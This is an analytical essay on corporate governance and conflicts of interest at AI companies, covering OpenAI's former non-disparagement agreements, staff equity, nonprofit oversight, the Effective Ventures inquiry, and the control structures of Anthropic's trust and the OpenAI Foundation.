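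### Giving up equity to keep the right to criticise

Some OpenAI staff knowingly faced such a choice. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement secret. As Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox, those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. For many researchers, that equity was most of what they owned.

One researcher on OpenAI's governance team had resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. He refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired the same month, said that he had also refused to sign and had turned down close to a million dollars.

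The governance researcher's refusal is the closest thing to a clean test in this section. The money was his own, and he had every reason to think he would lose it permanently. He decided before the press took an interest, when refusing would win him admiration only from a few colleagues and readers of AI safety forums. Jacob Hilton, another safety-minded researcher, later wrote that he had signed only to keep his equity. Hilton is surely not a bad person, so his signing shows how strong the pressure was. If 20% of selfless people and 2% of others would refuse, a selfless person is ten times as likely to refuse as someone who is not selfless.

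Within days of Piper's report, OpenAI released former staff from the agreements and promised not to take anyone's equity, so the governance researcher kept his. He hadn't expected to, so this doesn't weaken the evidence about his motives. His later fame as a critic does weaken it a little, because he may have hoped for some. Aschenbrenner's motives are harder to judge, because he soon launched an investment fund that bet on AI, and being free of OpenAI's restrictions was useful to him commercially in many ways.

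Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as busy executives sometimes do. But the clause protected OpenAI from its best-informed critics, and he removed it only when the public found out. This counts against him whether he knowingly allowed the clause or failed to check what he was signing.

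Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem, since it had not threatened to take away equity that people had already earned. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, said that this conflicted with the company's mission, and released the people who had signed them. It too acted only after the embarrassment at OpenAI had drawn attention to such agreements.

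### Are safety staff swayed by their shares?

People who stay at an AI company don't have to give up their equity or their freedom to speak, but critics argue that the equity sways them anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set off an unusually frank argument about this when he moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he would help design Claude's character. He also gave a double-digit probability that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

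A reader asked why Carlsmith would then accept shares, when his work might lead him to conclude that Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said shares might bias his view of how dangerous a model was, or give him a reason to prefer what was good for shareholders even if he saw the danger clearly. He decided to take them for now, partly because he could give money away, but also because he valued security, freedom and being able to help his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons weren't altruistic. He said he would keep reviewing the decision and might give up the shares later.

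Colleagues who already worked at Anthropic defended him. One wrote that he had argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and had never noticed his shares influencing his judgment. He thought his friends, his secure job and the pleasure of being an insider probably biased him far more. Critics answered that people don't notice most of what influences them, which fits the research on introspection. They added that if friends are an even bigger source of bias than shares, an employee should guard against both.

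Both sides gave too little weight to the size of the decision. Suppose a safety researcher owns $5 million in Anthropic shares and recommends delaying a release. If the delay lowers the share price by 2%, the researcher loses $100,000 on paper, and one person's advice may not change the outcome anyway. Someone in that position could plausibly give the money little thought. But if the researcher comes to believe that Anthropic should drop out of the race, as Carlsmith thinks it someday might have to, nearly all of the $5 million is at risk. We can't tell what the researcher would say then from years of honest advice about small delays.

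One suggestion was for AI companies to pay safety staff entirely in cash, which would remove their incentive to protect the share price but not their wish to keep a good job. Carlsmith noted that if the cash was worth less than the equity, people who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to do other work. Another commenter thought shares might even help inside the company, because a researcher who says "this will cost me too" is harder to dismiss. That applies only to researchers who do speak up. Outsiders can't hear those conversations, so they have more reason to trust someone who holds no shares.

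Employees can also reduce the conflict without refusing their shares. One Anthropic employee in the discussion had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity, the most that the company would match. On the figures above, the same pledge would still leave the researcher with $2.5 million of personal wealth at risk. Both selfless and self-interested people would take the shares, so we learn little about Carlsmith from his doing so, although his candour about his reasons is mildly reassuring. He would face a real conflict test if he came to believe that his work required him to give up his shares.

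## What holds leaders to the mission if their motives fail

On the illustrative figures given earlier, an observer who weighed Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its rewritten safety policy would be only about 63% confident that its founders are selfless in the ordinary sense. Even selfless founders can fall into motivated reasoning or hand over to somebody worse. An outsider can therefore ask who could overrule or remove the leader, and whether they have ever done so. The answer to the first question is usually in charters and stock market filings. Answering the second requires a track record, because a power that nobody has used may be unnecessary or ineffective.

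### Why people trust nonprofits

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the classic account of why donors can trust a nonprofit a little more than a profit-making firm. Buyers can't check the quality of some services. Someone who pays an organisation to feed a stranger abroad never sees the meal, so the owner of a profit-making firm could deliver half the food and keep the difference. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to distribute that surplus to the people who control it. Its managers therefore gain much less by cheating, which gives donors some reason to trust them even without knowing their character.

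The argument fits AI safety nonprofits well, since their donors can't count the catastrophes that didn't happen. But Hansmann recognised that managers could get around the rule by paying themselves too much. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer later argued that managers can also take a surplus as perks, which are worth less to them than cash. If cutting quality saves $100,000, an owner gains $100,000. A nonprofit's director who can spend the money only on a nicer office and better flights might value those at $30,000, so the director still has a reason to cut quality, but a weaker one than the owner has.

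The rule against pocketing the surplus doesn't stop directors from seeking status, since they may still spend all of it on projects that make them famous.

A nonprofit can also set up a company or turn its business into one. The law requires a charity's assets to keep serving its purpose, so the charity should receive fair value for what it gives up, but someone has to work out that value and insist on it. OpenAI's founding document ruled out private gain, but Greg Brockman ended up with a stake worth nearly $30 billion.

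### Nonprofit boards and the Effective Ventures inquiry

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board is usually the only body that can dismiss its head. Board members often choose their own successors, and donors can rarely sue. Boards do sometimes remove leaders from their posts, as GiveWell's did to Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, in January 2008.

Most boards also have a conflict-of-interest policy, under which members typically have to declare their interests and leave the room when a decision affects them. In Part VI of Form 990, nonprofits report how many board members are independent, whether they have such a policy, whether their leaders make yearly disclosures, and whether they have a policy to protect whistleblowers. Ticking "yes" is easy, so a "no" is more informative.

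The British charity Effective Ventures reported itself to the Charity Commission eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the commission opened a formal inquiry a month later. According to the commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), Effective Ventures then held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The commission doesn't name them, but Nick Beckstead held the first role and William MacAskill the second.

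The commission found it unclear at any given time whether the two men were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Effective Ventures had rules on conflicts of interest but gave its trustees and staff no formal training or guidance on using them. It didn't require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. As its income grew, it didn't follow its financial policies or review them regularly, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

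The Charity Commission judged the charity's conduct after the collapse much more favourably. The other trustees excluded the two men from decisions about the bankruptcy, set the FTX money aside, took legal advice and eventually returned $4.2 million. Both men resigned during the inquiry. The commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which fairly describes the trustees' conduct but doesn't convey how weak the controls had been.

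The inquiry's published findings don't discuss the warnings about Bankman-Fried that the movement's leaders reportedly received in 2018, so they can't settle whether the leaders should have acted on those warnings. Like most regulators, the commission also stepped in only after the damage was done. But a donor could have spotted the main weakness in early 2022 by noticing that the same people held roles at both the organisation making a grant and the one receiving it.

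### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic announced a trust that would let people with no financial interest in the company choose most of its board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust holds a single Class T share, which brings no income but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, had joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees own no equity in the company.

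*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three current trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is empty. Shah is the only one left of the original five, who included Paul Christiano and Zachary Robinson. The trust is now less open to the charge that effective altruists run it, but it has lost Christiano, its best-known AI safety researcher. thezvi thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

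The trustees cannot sack Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it and replace any who refused. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

So far the trust has appointed directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It has never publicly removed a director or overruled Anthropic's management. It has also been slow to make appointments. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written on 7 October, describes a board with seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust, the two Amodeis,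 and one director elected by investors, so for about five months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. Under the rules at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a three-to-three tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

The directors the trust appoints also have more of a financial interest in Anthropic than the trustees do. Financial Express reports that Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the listing price, and that a donor-advised fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more. Directors of most companies own shares, and he can't take money back from the fund, but a delay that lowered Anthropic's value would cost both him and the causes he supports.

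### What the listing gave the founders

The founders' special share, called Class F, is newer than the trust. In September 2026, the company asked its shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The share gives Founder LLC 50.1% of the votes, including in elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast those votes, so any four of the others can outvote Dario Amodei. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

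Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares, worth roughly $280 million, in the listing without weakening this control. Their remaining shares give them another 1.6% of the votes each, so together they can cast about 61%. Amodei also votes 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreements that give him those votes as irrevocable. The Class F share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the entity for 90 days.

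Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and need protection from market pressure, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This is reasonable, since investors who paid $83 a share may not welcome a long pause, and Anthropic warns them that its purpose could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. Control by seven people is also safer than control by one, as Elon Musk has at SpaceX. But founders who wanted to keep power would have made the same argument, so the arrangement is weak evidence about their motives, and it makes them harder to restrain.

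For years it was unclear how far the founders could restrain the trust in return. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the agreement that set the terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on LessWrong, complained that the company had described this power only vaguely. In the company's latest certificate, loops found no such power and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

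Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its October filing. thezvi, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote on whether to do so through their own class of stock, which they lose if they join a rival, as Rijo notes. The trust can therefore restrain the founders only while enough staff support it. That offers some protection, since many staff joined because they worry about AI. But they also own shares, and OpenAI's employees had a share sale at stake when they demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023.

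Some smaller details also favour the founders. Because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, its committee for nominating directors doesn't have to be independent, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also describes a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In that committee's favour, neither member is a founder.

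Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's purpose and the people it affects. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty. The purpose is broad enough to cover almost any decision. Willison (2026) found that the company had reworded it once, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit. The change seems harmless, but it shows that a stated purpose can change.

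### The OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities in their states, and they began asking questions. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited its talks with the two offices for the decision.

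The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the deal on several conditions:

- When the company's directors decide about safety and security, they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
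- The foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

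On paper, the first two conditions are stricter than Anthropic's equivalent. Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh safety against profit, but OpenAI's are not when the decision is about safety. The two state officials can also enforce their conditions without owning shares or needing anyone's vote.

But at the time of the deal, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The condition about separate directors required only one more besides Kolter, with a deadline in October 2026. Anyone can check whether OpenAI met it by comparing the two lists of directors. Most of the foundation's wealth is also in OpenAI shares, so halting a major model could cost it billions that it would otherwise give away.

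Outsiders can't yet tell whether the safety committee would stop a release that Altman wanted. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but that doesn't settle the question, because the explanation came from the company's own safety chief.

### A checklist for outsiders

Five questions cover most of what these cases have in common:

1. Does the supervising body have independent members, who don't owe their jobs, fortunes or friendships to the leader?
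2. Can they remove the leader, and can anyone reverse the decision?
3. Do they get information that the leader hasn't chosen for them?
4. Do they have money of their own for lawyers, staff and outside experts?
5. Can employees tell them about a problem without losing their jobs or savings?

The table applies the questions to Effective Ventures in early 2022 and to Anthropic at its listing.

| Question | Effective Ventures, early 2022 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
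|---|---|---|
| Independent members | Two trustees worked for or advised a major donor | Trustees own no shares, but some of the directors they appoint do |
| Power to remove | Trustees could dismiss staff, and only the regulator could easily remove a trustee | The trust can replace most directors, but founders and employees can together overrule it |
| Information | No duty on new trustees to disclose conflicts, and poor financial controls | The company must tell the trust in advance about certain major actions |
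| Own money | Depended on a few large donors | The trust's share pays nothing |
| Protection for staff | The regulator later asked for clearer handling of complaints | State law protects some safety staff, and the company has dropped its bans on criticism |

Effective Ventures already did badly on nearly every question months before anyone outside FTX knew of the fraud. Anthropic does better, but its trust's share brings in no income, so the trust presumably relies on Anthropic to pay for any investigation of Anthropic. A company worth $1.5 trillion could easily afford to guarantee the trust a separate budget for several years. The law in the last row is California's SB 53, which bars large AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. OpenAI's foundation has far more money of its own than Anthropic's trust, but it started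 with fewer independent members.

A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a board has a 70% chance of learning about a dangerous decision, a 60% chance of being willing to act if it learns, a 90% chance of having the legal power, and a 50% chance of making its own decision stick. Its chance of stopping the dangerous decision is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 19%. In 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman and was willing to use it, but couldn't make the firing stick, so stronger legal powers would have made almost no difference.

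### Can good structures make motives unimportant?

Some people conclude from cases like these that outsiders should stop worrying about motives. Banks count the tills so that they don't have to rely on their cashiers' honesty. If independent directors have enough information and can remove a reckless chief executive, a selfish one will behave much like a selfless one, and the arrangement will still work when someone else takes over. Outsiders also won't have to guess at a stranger's motives, which the experiments on judging do-gooders suggest they do badly.

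Leaders are harder to supervise than a cashier, who can't choose the auditor. Leaders often choose the first board, know its members socially and control most of what it hears. A leader who wants to escape supervision has years to work on it, while the supervisors usually have other jobs. Leaders can also rewrite the rules. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025, and Anthropic's founders gained their 50.1% just as the public was about to buy shares. Bankman-Fried never created a real board.

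Both views are partly right. The checks that leaders set up for themselves depended a good deal on the leaders' willingness to accept them. The attorneys general got their way with OpenAI because Altman couldn't replace them and had no shares to offer them. The cases suggest that motives matter less when someone outside the organisation can overrule a leader, which is a reason to prefer laws and public regulators where they exist. But regulators have faults too. They may know little about AI, and an administration that attacks a company for political reasons is not a neutral supervisor.

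The structure a leader chooses is also evidence of the leader's motives. Leaders give up control when they grant outsiders a power they can't take back, so that choice works as a conflict test. Anthropic's founders gave a trust the right to choose most of the board, which few founders have done, but they passed only part of the test because they can still overrule the trust with their employees' help. OpenAI's conditions bind its leaders but reveal less about their motives, because the company accepted those conditions under pressure from officials who could have gone to court.

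In her foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that the company has made progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary by the trust, and Anthropic plans to publish a new edition every year. Outsiders can check each edition for disagreement between the trustees and the company. They can also watch how quickly the trust fills its empty seats and whether anyone it appoints has ever told an AI company to stop.
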